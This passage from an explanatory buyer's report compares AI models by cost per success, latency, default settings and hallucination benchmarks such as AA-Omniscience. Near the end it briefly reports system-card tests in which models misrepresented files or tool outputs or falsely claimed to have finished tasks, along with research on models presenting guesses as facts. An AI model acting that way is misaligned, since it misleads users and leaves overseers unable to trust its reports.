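Ranking by cost reverses the order in the first two rows, where the more expensive model leads by a single point. In the other three, the cheaper model is at least as good, so buyers can save money without giving up capability. Artificial Analysis tends to highlight surprising comparisons in its announcements, so these examples are not a random sample.

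The reversal is much larger when buyers can accept a lower score. In June, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 at $0.04 per task, while Opus 4.8 scored 12 points more at about 45 times the cost. Fable 5.2 now has the highest score and the highest cost. Its token prices match GPT-6.2 Astra's and are four times the median, and it produced 275 million output tokens on the Index, against a median of 72.8 million, according to Artificial Analysis.

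Buyers can't use these figures to follow costs over time, because the tasks change. Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per Index task on 1 September 2026 and $7.63 on 9 September. Its score fell from 66 to 53 over the same eight days, so Artificial Analysis had most likely switched to harder tests.

The average also covers very different kinds of work. One AA-Briefcase task cost almost $18 with Opus 5, and answering a refund question should cost a tiny fraction of that. The retailer can use the Index to see which models tend to be expensive, but not to set a budget.

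### Leaderboards that plot cost against score

Other leaderboards plot each model's score against its cost and mark the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on one measure without being worse on the other. Along the frontier, a higher score always comes with a higher cost. Buyers can use the frontier to rule out other models, but not to choose among the models on it.

Princeton University hosts one such site, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The accompanying paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, describes 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, including coding and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each. Higher reasoning effort often lowered accuracy, so spending more on tokens did not reliably produce more successes.

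Princeton argues for plotting cost because one agent can cost 100 times as much as another and be only 1% better. A ranking by score alone would put the expensive agent first without showing its cost. That example is extreme, but wasted spending seems to be common. Princeton's *USACO Episodic + Semantic* covers an agent that solves programming contest problems, run with 12 combinations of model and effort setting from 2025. Only three of the 12 runs were on the frontier. For each of the remaining nine, another run was either more accurate at no higher cost or cheaper with no loss of accuracy.

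ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also plots score against cost per task. ARC Prize is a non-profit that designs puzzles to test how well AI systems adapt to unfamiliar problems. Its chart connects each model's results at different effort settings into a curve. The curves typically flatten as effort increases, so the last few points of a score tend to cost the most. Ranking one model's settings from cheapest to most expensive puts the lowest score first, but near the top of the curve a buyer loses very little of the score by choosing a cheaper setting.

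*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in the competition solved 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark, at a computing cost of $0.20 per puzzle. That is about $0.83 per solved puzzle. But the team's system couldn't solve the remaining puzzles at that price, because a system that can't work out a puzzle's rule will probably fail again on the next attempt.

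Researchers selected the tasks in all of these tests. Arena, whose ranking by votes did not account for price, now also measures the cost of work that users choose themselves. It analysed more than 1.7 million sessions in which people gave tasks to agents, and added the cost of completing a task and a Pareto frontier to its agent leaderboard. Users can filter the ranking by code, chat and other work. These costs should reflect ordinary use better than a benchmark does, although companies may give their own agents different tasks from those people bring to a public website.

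### Forty-four invoices

An agent that is expensive to run can also be the least accurate on a company's own task. Rui Yang Teo describes such a case in the World Economic Forum's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026). Teo did the research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a co-author and a company that handles more than $75 billion in supplier invoices a year. They built a system of agents that investigates invoice errors and passes the ones it can't resolve to a person.

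The researchers ran four combinations of models on the same 44 invoices. The most expensive combination used the strongest reasoning model available and a premium model for reading documents. It resolved 91% of the invoices without help, failing on four. A budget combination resolved 95%, and a mid-priced one resolved all 44.

Every failure came when the agent had to weigh five competing rules to decide whether an invoice was a duplicate. Teo attributes this to the strongest model reasoning too much and hesitating over borderline matches that a simpler model just flagged. The premium combination cost more and succeeded less often than the mid-priced one, so its cost per successful invoice was higher no matter how much checking cost.

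The test is too small to show that cheaper models are generally better at this work. The premium combination failed on four invoices that the mid-priced one resolved. If the two were equally good, all four would go against the premium combination by chance one time in 16. Teo acknowledges that 44 invoices can't give a final ranking and that their errors were clearly defined. The stronger model might do better on the ambiguous cases that people find hardest.

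In the fourth combination, the researchers kept the premium reasoning model but tried to save money by using a cheaper model to read the documents. The reasoning model then used about 68% more computation per invoice because it had to clean up the badly extracted text. A buyer who compared document readers on their own, by price or by score, would have missed this, so the cost per finished task has to cover the whole system.

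The company's own records suggest that it may have bigger problems than its choice of model. One regional division already processed 97% of its invoices without human help, while another processed 67%. This 30-point gap is more than three times the difference between the best and worst combinations in the test. Teo attributes the gap to factors such as suppliers with several bank accounts and inconsistent tax treatment.

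### Amazon's Ergo

In the invoice test, buyers could save money without losing accuracy. Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model for coding and agents, is much cheaper but fails more often. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) describes Ergo's launch on 1 December 2026 as part of a race to offer businesses far cheaper AI.

Amazon (2026) tested Ergo on software tasks from its own businesses, which it had kept out of the model's training data. Ergo completed 65.4% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85.3%. Ergo cost an average of $1.41 per task. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports Amazon's claim that this was a tenth of Opus 5.5's cost, which would put Opus at about $14 per task.

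Ranking by cost therefore reverses the ranking by score. If checking is free, a success costs about $2.16 with Ergo and $16.50 with Opus. By the break-even formula, the two cost the same when each check costs about $40, or 24 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. If Amazon's figures hold for a company's own work and retries are independent, Ergo is cheaper unless each check takes longer than that.

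If Ergo keeps failing on the same tasks and an engineer has to finish them, Opus becomes cheaper once taking over a failed task costs more than about $64, or 38 minutes of the engineer's time. Many software tasks would take longer than that, so Opus could easily be the better choice despite costing ten times as much per run. The Rundown AI similarly advises teams to compare the cost of an accepted result, because retries and human review could reduce Ergo's savings.

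Amazon selected the tasks and sells access to Ergo, so other buyers may get different results. Even in Amazon's own table, the ranking depends on the benchmark. Ergo beat Opus 5.5 by 74.2% to 71.3% on the public benchmark DeepSWE, but Opus won by 60.1% to 20.5% on Amazon's private test of very long tasks. Ergo's clearest advantage is over Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model, which completed fewer of the software tasks (58.6%) at a higher cost ($1.58 each).

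The tenfold saving also depends on how many tokens each model uses. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, while Ergo costs $1 and $3. If both used the same number of tokens, Opus would cost roughly four to seven times as much, so it probably used more tokens than Ergo in Amazon's test.

In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the developer Bien reports a smaller saving on a different kind of task. Bien gave both models the transcript of a podcast episode and had them prepare titles, links and a summary for the episode's web page. Opus cost $1.04 and Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35, depending on charges missing from the logs. Ergo used 23% more output tokens than Opus, but its tokens were so cheap that the extra ones added little to the cost.

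Ergo's page had 20 verified links and Opus's had 32. Opus also followed the format more closely, and asked whether to leave out a personal topic that Ergo included without asking. But Ergo opened the pages it linked to and found that one start-up's team was joining another company, which Opus missed. Bien judged Opus's advantages worth three to five times the price for this work, but still plans to use Ergo for the next episodes.

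## Waiting time: fast coding models and the default settings of Claude Code

A cheap and correct result can still arrive too late to be useful. An agent's waiting time depends on how long the model takes to start each step, how much it writes, how fast it writes and how long its tools run:

total time = steps × (time to first token + output tokens / tokens per second + tool time)

Each term inside the brackets is an average for one step. Tool time covers work such as searching a database or running a program's tests. The table applies the formula to two imaginary models that each need 20 steps for the same task.

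| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 2 seconds | 1 second |
| Output tokens per step | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per second | 60 | 150 |
| Time per step without tools | 52 seconds | 7.7 seconds |
| 20 steps without tools | 17 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| 20 steps with 10 seconds of tool time each | 21 minutes | 5.9 minutes |

Without tools, D finishes almost seven times sooner, although it generates tokens only 2.5 times as fast. Most of the remaining difference comes from D writing fewer tokens per step. If it wrote 3,000 per step, as C does, it would need 7 minutes. Slow tools narrow the gap, because a faster model can't make a database respond sooner. A laboratory that advertises tokens per second gives buyers only one of the five numbers in the formula.

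### Voice calls and background work

In conversation, people usually reply within a fraction of a second. If the retailer uses its support agent for phone calls, the delay before the first spoken word matters most, because the agent can generate the rest of the answer while it talks. Reasoning before answering makes this delay much longer. Even at D's speed, 1,000 tokens of reasoning would leave the caller in silence for almost eight seconds.

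Delays matter less in text chat, but a refund may take several steps: finding the order, checking the rules, issuing the payment and writing the reply. These four steps would take about three and a half minutes with C and half a minute with D. An agent that checks invoices overnight could use either model, and most teams in the Berkeley study could also let their agents work in the background.

Programmers often fall in between. They can leave an agent to work alone, but many read each result and direct the next step, so they spend much of the day waiting. Several companies have built models for these users and advertised their speed more prominently than their benchmark scores.

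### Grok Code Fast 1

Elon Musk's company xAI released one of the first fast coding models, Grok Code Fast 1, in August 2025. The launch post, *Grok Code Fast 1* (2025), describes a model for everyday programming, priced at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. According to Notebookcheck, xAI put the model's speed at 160 tokens per second. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that xAI's chart showed Gemini 2.5 Pro at about 92 tokens per second, Claude Sonnet 4 at about 79 and GPT-5 at about 50.

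xAI counted only the tokens of the final response. Grok Code Fast 1 is a reasoning model, so a developer may wait through a good deal of reasoning before that response begins. The chart also gives no number of steps or tokens per task, so it can't show which model finishes a piece of work first.

xAI published a single benchmark score, 70.8% on the coding test SWE-Bench Verified, which it measured with its own software. Early users found the model fast but prone to mistakes on complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *X.AI just launched its first code model named Grok Code Fast 1*. xAI argued that benchmarks like SWE-Bench miss much of what developers experience when working with an agent. Experienced programmers rated the model on everyday tasks during training, and xAI released several test versions under the codename "sonic" to respond to feedback. So xAI trained the model partly to suit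 users' judgement, although a quick rating may miss bugs that appear later.

Programmers on OpenRouter had mostly preferred Anthropic's models, but Demirer and colleagues found that Grok Code Fast 1 took the lead in programming and gained a very large share of all tokens within a week. This looks like the evidence missing from their comparison of hosts that developers will choose a less capable model to save time, although the model was also free for many of them.

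### How much free access explains

Seven coding tools, including Cursor and GitHub Copilot, offered Grok Code Fast 1 free at launch. GitHub's *Grok Code Fast 1 is rolling out in public preview* (2025) said free access in Copilot would end on 10 September 2025. Users of Kilo Code, another of the seven, processed 169 billion of the model's tokens in the first four days, and the company reported that the model reached 66% of usage on its tool. Kilo's *A wild week* called this evidence of "the power of pricing in this market" and reported that xAI had extended the free offer because of it.

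According to Kilo's *How xAI's Grok Code Fast Could Shatter the OpenAI-Anthropic Duopoly*, Claude Sonnet 4's share of programming on OpenRouter fell from almost 50% to less than 17%. However, Demirer and colleagues found no change in the usage trends of Claude Sonnet 4 or the other leading models. Both findings can be true if total usage nearly tripled, because a constant amount of usage would then fall from 50% to 17% of the total. Demirer and colleagues conclude that Grok Code Fast 1 expanded the market. Much of its early usage was probably extra work that developers would not have paid Claude's prices for.

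Free access doesn't fully explain Grok Code Fast 1's popularity. In late 2025, Aubakirova and colleagues found that it had the most traffic of any reasoning model on OpenRouter even when they excluded free launch access. It had overtaken Gemini 2.5 Pro only in the previous few weeks, well after its launch.

But free use lasted longer than the launch offers suggested. A reply in *Is grok code fast 1 free now?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, confirmed that the model was still free there a few months later. *The Free Ride is REALLY Over*, by Darko from Kilo, also describes months of free use and credits the giveaway with getting developers "hooked". Kilo sells access to paid models, so it had a reason to dramatize the end of free access. Developers may still have paid nothing for some of the later traffic that OpenRouter counted as paid, if xAI or a coding tool covered the bill.

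The free offer therefore explains most of the first surge and an unknown part of the later lead. Even the full price was low, so the usage figures can't separate the appeal of speed from the appeal of cheap tokens. Kilo also quoted a user who said, "I don't need speed, I need depth and sound architectural decisions."

Grok Code Fast 1 did not keep its lead. GitHub withdrew it from Copilot on 15 May 2026 because xAI was retiring it, according to *Upcoming deprecation of Grok Code Fast 1* (2026). In July, Musk's company, renamed SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5, which he described as comparable to Anthropic's Opus models but "faster, more token-efficient and lower cost". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives its prices as $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, which are ten and four times the prices of Grok Code Fast 1. The company still advertised speed, but now also presented a chart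 on which Grok 4.5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks.

### Speed from smaller models, faster chips and higher prices

Cursor also built a fast model. Cursor's *Composer* reported that the model generated tokens four times as fast as similar models. Lee Robinson of Cursor told a conference that Composer scored slightly below the best models of late 2025 on the company's own tests. AI Engineer, which organised the conference, pointed out in its notes on the talk that generating tokens four times as fast does not mean finishing tasks four times as fast.

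Cursor's developers later tried to reduce the number of tokens too. When they trained Composer 2.5, they rewarded brevity as well as success, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Shorter outputs reduce waiting, as D's shorter steps do.

*Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* (2026) announced a smaller version of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex that produced more than 1,000 tokens per second on special chips from Cerebras. The Decoder reported that the smaller model was less capable, scoring 58.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 compared with 77.3% for the full model.

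At 1,000 tokens per second, model C would generate each step in 5 seconds instead of 52. But with 10 seconds of tool time per step, its 20 steps would still take 5 minutes, two-thirds of it spent on tools. Faster chips save less and less time once generation is no longer the slowest part.

Fixing mistakes can also use up the time a fast model saves. Vaughan (2026), in *GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*, describes a test in which the fast model wrote a simple snake game in 50 seconds and the full model took 6 minutes. The fast model's game had two bugs, a memory leak and a collision-detection error, which took further passes to fix. Vaughan took this single example from someone else's test, so it is only an illustration.

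The formula for cost per success also works for time. Suppose Codex-Spark takes 50 seconds per attempt and succeeds 58.4% of the time, while the full model takes 6 minutes and succeeds 77.3% of the time. If retries are independent, Codex-Spark delivers a correct result sooner on average unless checking each attempt takes more than about 15 minutes. This favours Codex-Spark on small tasks. Retries may not help on long ones, because Vaughan also relays a finding that Codex-Spark starts to drift after six to eight reasoning steps, compared with 12 or more for the full model.

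Anthropic's fast mode for Fable 5.2 lets buyers pay more for speed without giving up capability. If Fable behaved like model C, running at 2.5 times the usual speed would cut the 20-step task from 17 minutes to about 7. At double the price, the 60,000 output tokens would cost $2.40 more, and the input tokens would also cost twice as much. Ten idle minutes cost about $17 for an engineer who earns $100 an hour, so the surcharge could easily be worthwhile, though it would have no benefit for an agent that runs overnight.

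### Pass rates and seconds on the same tasks

Model makers rarely measure speed on the same tasks they use for scores. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) measured both on the same 15 tasks, for open-weight models running on a single consumer graphics card. The tasks used public-transport and city data, and included cleaning a timetable and matching museums to the nearest stop. Each model attempted every task five times, and a program checked the files the model produced.

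The table gives results for eight versions of Alibaba's Qwen that the researchers had compressed to fit on the card. The sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Model | Pass rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 2B | 10.7% | 39.6 seconds |
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 77.3% | 30.3 seconds |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 80.0% | 42.9 seconds |
| Qwen 3.5, 27B | 98.7% | 79.0 seconds |
| Qwen 3.5, 35B with 3B active | 93.3% | 23.3 seconds |
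| Qwen 3.6, 27B | 96.0% | 85.8 seconds |
| Qwen 3.6, 35B with 3B active | 97.3% | 25.7 seconds |
| Qwen 3.8, 27B | 93.3% | 44.5 seconds |

The most accurate model was among the slowest. It took about three times as long as the 35B version of Qwen 3.6 and passed only one more of the 75 attempts (74 instead of 73). A statistical test found no reliable difference in pass rate among the four best Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 models. The two 35B models are fast because they use only about 3 billion of their parameters for each token, although other differences may contribute.

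On these tasks, the smallest model was slower than the 4B and both 35B models because it often repeated tool calls without making progress. Including its failed attempts, it took 581 seconds per success, compared with 56 for Qwen 3.8.

Taking more steps was often worth the wait. The eight models passed 43.7% of attempts in a median of 12.9 seconds when they had to answer in one response, and 80.8% in a median of 40.8 seconds when they could inspect files, run code and correct their work. The multi-step approach used a median of 12 model calls instead of one and about 50 times as many tokens, but took only about three times as long.

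These times come from one machine and one set of easily checked tasks, so the models could rank differently on a hosted service with thousands of users. The researchers also ran Qwen 3.8 at medium reasoning effort, after trial runs at its very high default used up the response limit on reasoning and returned nothing. Its result therefore comes from a cheaper and faster setting than the default.

### Published scores and default settings

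Laboratories often publish scores from the highest effort setting, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.2, but give product users a lower one. The difference can be large. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 23 points lower on the Artificial Analysis Index at low effort.

Default settings may also affect rankings. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 came third on several independent coding benchmarks, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but first on Cursor's own CursorBench when every model ran at its default settings in Cursor's software. The tasks also differed, so the defaults may explain only part of the difference in rank. Still, a buyer who never changes the settings should give more weight to tests run at the defaults.

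Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, provides the clearest evidence that a default can change a product's quality. In spring 2026, users complained for about six weeks that it had become worse, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic had traced similar complaints to infrastructure faults in 2025, but its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the 2026 complaints to three changes to the product.

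| Change in 2026 | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

### The lower effort setting

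Anthropic lowered the first default effort level to cut waiting. When it added Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February, it set the effort to high. Some users found that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Anthropic reported that in its internal tests medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency for the majority of tasks". Medium effort also avoided the occasional very long waits and helped users stay within their usage limits.

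A median would not show the problem Anthropic was trying to solve. If 95 requests take 10 seconds each and five take 5 minutes each, the median is 10 seconds, but a developer who sends those 100 requests in a day will see the screen appear frozen five times. Buyers who care about such delays need to know how long the slowest requests take.

Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to see and change, but most users stayed on medium. After more complaints, it restored high effort as the default and called the original decision "the wrong tradeoff". By the time it published its account, the default was extra-high for the newer Opus 4.7 and high for every other model.

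In this case Anthropic gave up some capability to reduce waiting, and customers objected, so laboratories don't always neglect waiting time for the sake of capability. The customers who complained may not represent all users. Most users kept the medium setting, either because it suited them or because they never thought about it. Anthropic published no figures for the loss of quality or the time saved, so outsiders can't judge the trade. Even a small average loss could have fallen mainly on the hardest tasks, where users would notice it most.

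### Two changes that passed internal tests

The second change was meant to make it faster and cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break. Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every turn for the rest of the session. The model therefore no longer had the reasoning behind its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The bug also stopped Claude Code from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The change probably increased the time and tokens some users spent.

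The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

The third change limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, which helped on hard problems but used more tokens. Anthropic had found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the instructions one at a time. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits.

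Before release, therefore, internal tests had detected a small loss from the first change and none from the other two. Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions, and to gradually introduce any change that might reduce intelligence. It also wants more of its staff to use the same version as customers.

Users could not have learned of the changes from published scores, because the models had not changed. The changes also applied to companies that used the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, but not to those that sent requests directly to Anthropic's programming interface. The retailer's experience with the same model could therefore have depended on how it accessed the model, so it should repeat its own tests when the software around the model changes, as well as when it switches models.

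## Wrong answers and abstentions: the AA-Omniscience test

When the retailer runs its own tests, it has to decide how to score a support agent that admits it doesn't know. Most benchmarks score this the same as a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring is one reason models still present guesses as facts. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI.

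### Why accuracy scores encourage guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers trace such errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only from examples. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear just once, their theory predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

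Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but this would lower its benchmark scores. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while an abstention earns none. Guessing is therefore better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA and SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit.

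A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. If a wrong answer costs L points, the average score for answering is

p − L(1 − p)

This is greater than zero only if p > L/(1 + L), so a model should answer if it is more than 50% sure when L is 1, 75% when L is 3 and 90% when L is 9. The table compares two imaginary models on 100 questions.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 50 |
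| Wrong answers | 40 | 10 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 40 |
| Score with L = 0 (accuracy) | 60 | 50 |
| Score with L = 1/3 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Score with L = 1 | 20 | 40 |

X has the higher accuracy, but Y has the higher score when L is more than one third. X attempts 40 more questions than Y, getting 10 more right and 30 more wrong. Those extra attempts are right 25% of the time, which is the break-even confidence for answering when L is one third.

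The retailer can estimate L from its own costs. If handing a conversation to staff costs $2 and a wrong answer costs $8, then a right answer saves $2 and a wrong one costs $6 more than a handover, so L is 6/2 = 3. X would cost the retailer an average of $3.20 per conversation, and Y $1.60.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can adjust how often it abstains. If the penalty is unstated, a model that guesses more does best under some scoring rules and one that abstains more does best under others, so no model is best under all of them unless it is always right. They would rather change the popular benchmarks than add new tests for hallucination, because a laboratory that trains a model to abstain could gain on one new test and lose on all the old ones.

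Their argument shows that guessing raises scores, but not how much of the hallucination in real models results from laboratories pursuing those scores. Companies that compete on the same benchmarks have released models that differ greatly in how often they abstain, so laboratories still have considerable freedom despite the incentive to guess.

### Questions and scoring in AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and two colleagues at Artificial Analysis, introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

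An automated system using GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous or easy ones. Each question has a short, exact answer. For example, one asks for the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is wrong.

The model has no documents or search tool. Artificial Analysis tells it that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks the answers. With n questions, c correct answers and i incorrect ones, the three main results are

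accuracy = c / n

hallucination rate = i / (n − c)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / n

The index uses a penalty of L = 1, so it runs from −100 to 100. A model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. Abstentions and partially correct answers add no points.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it is a percentage of only the questions that the model did not get right. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all questions. The questions are deliberately hard, so a customer asking ordinary questions would see far fewer errors.

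### Results at launch

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero when Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025. The table gives results for four models. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published percentages and the formulas.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | about 31% | 4.8 |
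| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 39% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 39% | 81% | about 49% | about −10 |

Different models led on each measure. Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of the four, and Opus had the highest index. GPT-5 was last of the four on both measures that count errors. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to its models' low hallucination rates, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to higher accuracy.

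The models also ranked differently on Omniscience than on the general Intelligence Index. MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b did well on general capability but poorly on Omniscience. Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B did poorly on general capability but well on Omniscience, where it beat more capable models such as Kimi K2 Thinking. By the ranking test, these results support a systematic divergence, because only one of the measures covers errors. But Jackson and colleagues don't report a correlation for all 36 models, so it is hard to tell how typical these reversals were.

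Larger open-weight models tended to answer more questions correctly, but they did not consistently hallucinate less. Models with higher index scores generally cost more to run, although Haiku scored higher than GPT-5 and cost much less.

The best model also depended on the subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and science. A hospital that chose by the overall index would have missed the most reliable model for health questions.

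### Standings in late 2026

Soon after the launch, Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the top score to 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It was 14 percentage points more accurate than Grok 4, which implies that Gemini's hallucination rate was still above 80%. It led because it answered more questions correctly, not because it abstained more often.

By August 2026 Claude Fable 5 led with 43 points and an accuracy of 65%, according to Artificial Analysis. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* noted that Fable 5 ranked first on accuracy and on the index but 15th on hallucination rate. In October Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models' scores fell.

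Even on this harder version, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 points in early December with an accuracy of 79%, both the highest of any model in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The difference between the two figures means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Those wrong answers made up more than half of the 21% it missed, so its hallucination rate was still above 50%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. Fable 5.2 took the top three places on the index at different effort settings, with the lowest of the three scoring 64, so neither Gemini model can have scored higher than that. At a 4% hallucination rate, this means their accuracy was about 65% or lower. If Argon answered 60% correctly, for example, it would be wrong on only 1.6% of all questions, and would suit any buyer with an L above about 1.8 better than Fable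 5.2.

A low hallucination rate can also mean that a model knows very little and usually abstains. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters judging by its name, took third place in December. In August an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that always abstained would have a hallucination rate of zero, and its index score of zero would have put it fourth at launch. Buyers therefore need to see accuracy and the hallucination rate together.

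Artificial Analysis keeps most of the questions private. When it launched version 1.1, it compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions and found an average difference of only 0.2 points, so laboratories do not seem to have raised their scores by training on the public questions. The test still has weaknesses. All the questions are in English, many of the sources are American or British, and GPT-5's role in writing the questions could favour related models.

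### What laboratories report about errors

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on the public AA-Omniscience questions for its September 2026 system card and reported a net score of 0.57, or 57 on the index's scale. This was slightly below Mythos 5's score, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5, which their nearly equal net scores don't show. If two models have equal net scores at L = 1, the one that abstains more is better for buyers with a higher L and worse for buyers with a lower L. A bank with a high L might reasonably have kept Mythos 5. Anthropic also published the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which a buyer needs to make this comparison.

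Anthropic's results are not directly comparable with those of Artificial Analysis. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 more than 57 points, while Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5, the same model with stricter safeguards, 43 points in August. Anthropic had no separate category for partially correct answers, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answered some of the questions put to Fable 5. These differences could explain at least part of the gap.

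The same card covers errors that matter more to a support agent. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated investigations on each model and looked for cases where the model misrepresented a file, a tool's output or something the user had written. Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less than earlier models and was also less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task. Anthropic reports the results as average scores on a ten-point scale, so a buyer can't tell how many conversations contain such an error.

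Anthropic has also changed which tests it includes in its cards. According to hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview has sections on factual errors in other languages and on questions with false premises, and its factual tests used three benchmarks. The hallucinations chapter in the 5.1 card has only one test of factual knowledge.

The hallucination rate in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra changed twice after publication. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of the post, which first gave 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. The claimed reduction from Sol to Astra was 66% with the original figures and 79% with the temporary ones. OpenAI later corrected Astra's results on a health benchmark in the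 system card because it had set up the test incorrectly.

Astra's 4.2% and Gemini 4's 4% are comparable only if both companies used the same questions and the same denominator. On AA-Omniscience, a model with a 4% hallucination rate could answer 1% of all questions wrongly or nearly 4%, depending on its accuracy.

Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) says that the model may have general limitations "such as hallucinations". This would apply to any language model, so it does not help a buyer choose. But Google DeepMind (2025) does measure factual errors. In December 2025 it published results from its own set of factuality tests, on which every model scored below 70% overall.

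Hallucination therefore only partly meets the omission test. Laboratories report on it, and Anthropic's card has most of what a buyer needs to compare two Claude models, but comparing models from different companies still requires an outside test such as AA-Omniscience.

### Errors with the document at hand

A support agent should get a refund rule from the shop's policy, not from memory, so a test of faithfulness to documents is more relevant to the retailer than a test of what the model knows. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, gives models a private set of articles and asks for a summary of each. Vectara's detection model scores every summary between 0 and 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

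Models can rank very differently on this test than on Vectara's hallucination leaderboard. The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals*, a secondary report, put GPT-5 at high effort among the best models on Vectara's leaderboard in late 2025, with a hallucination rate of about 1.4%. The same model had a rate of 81% on AA-Omniscience. Part of the gap arises because Vectara divides by all summaries, while Artificial Analysis divides only by the questions a model failed to answer correctly. But GPT-5 still answered about 49% of all AA-Omniscience questions wrongly.

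Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the tasks. To summarise an article faithfully, a model must not add anything the article doesn't support, which takes little knowledge. Small models can do this well. For example, Google's lightweight Gemini 2.0 Flash had a hallucination rate of about 0.7%. On AA-Omniscience, a model has to know an obscure fact or recognise that it doesn't know it.

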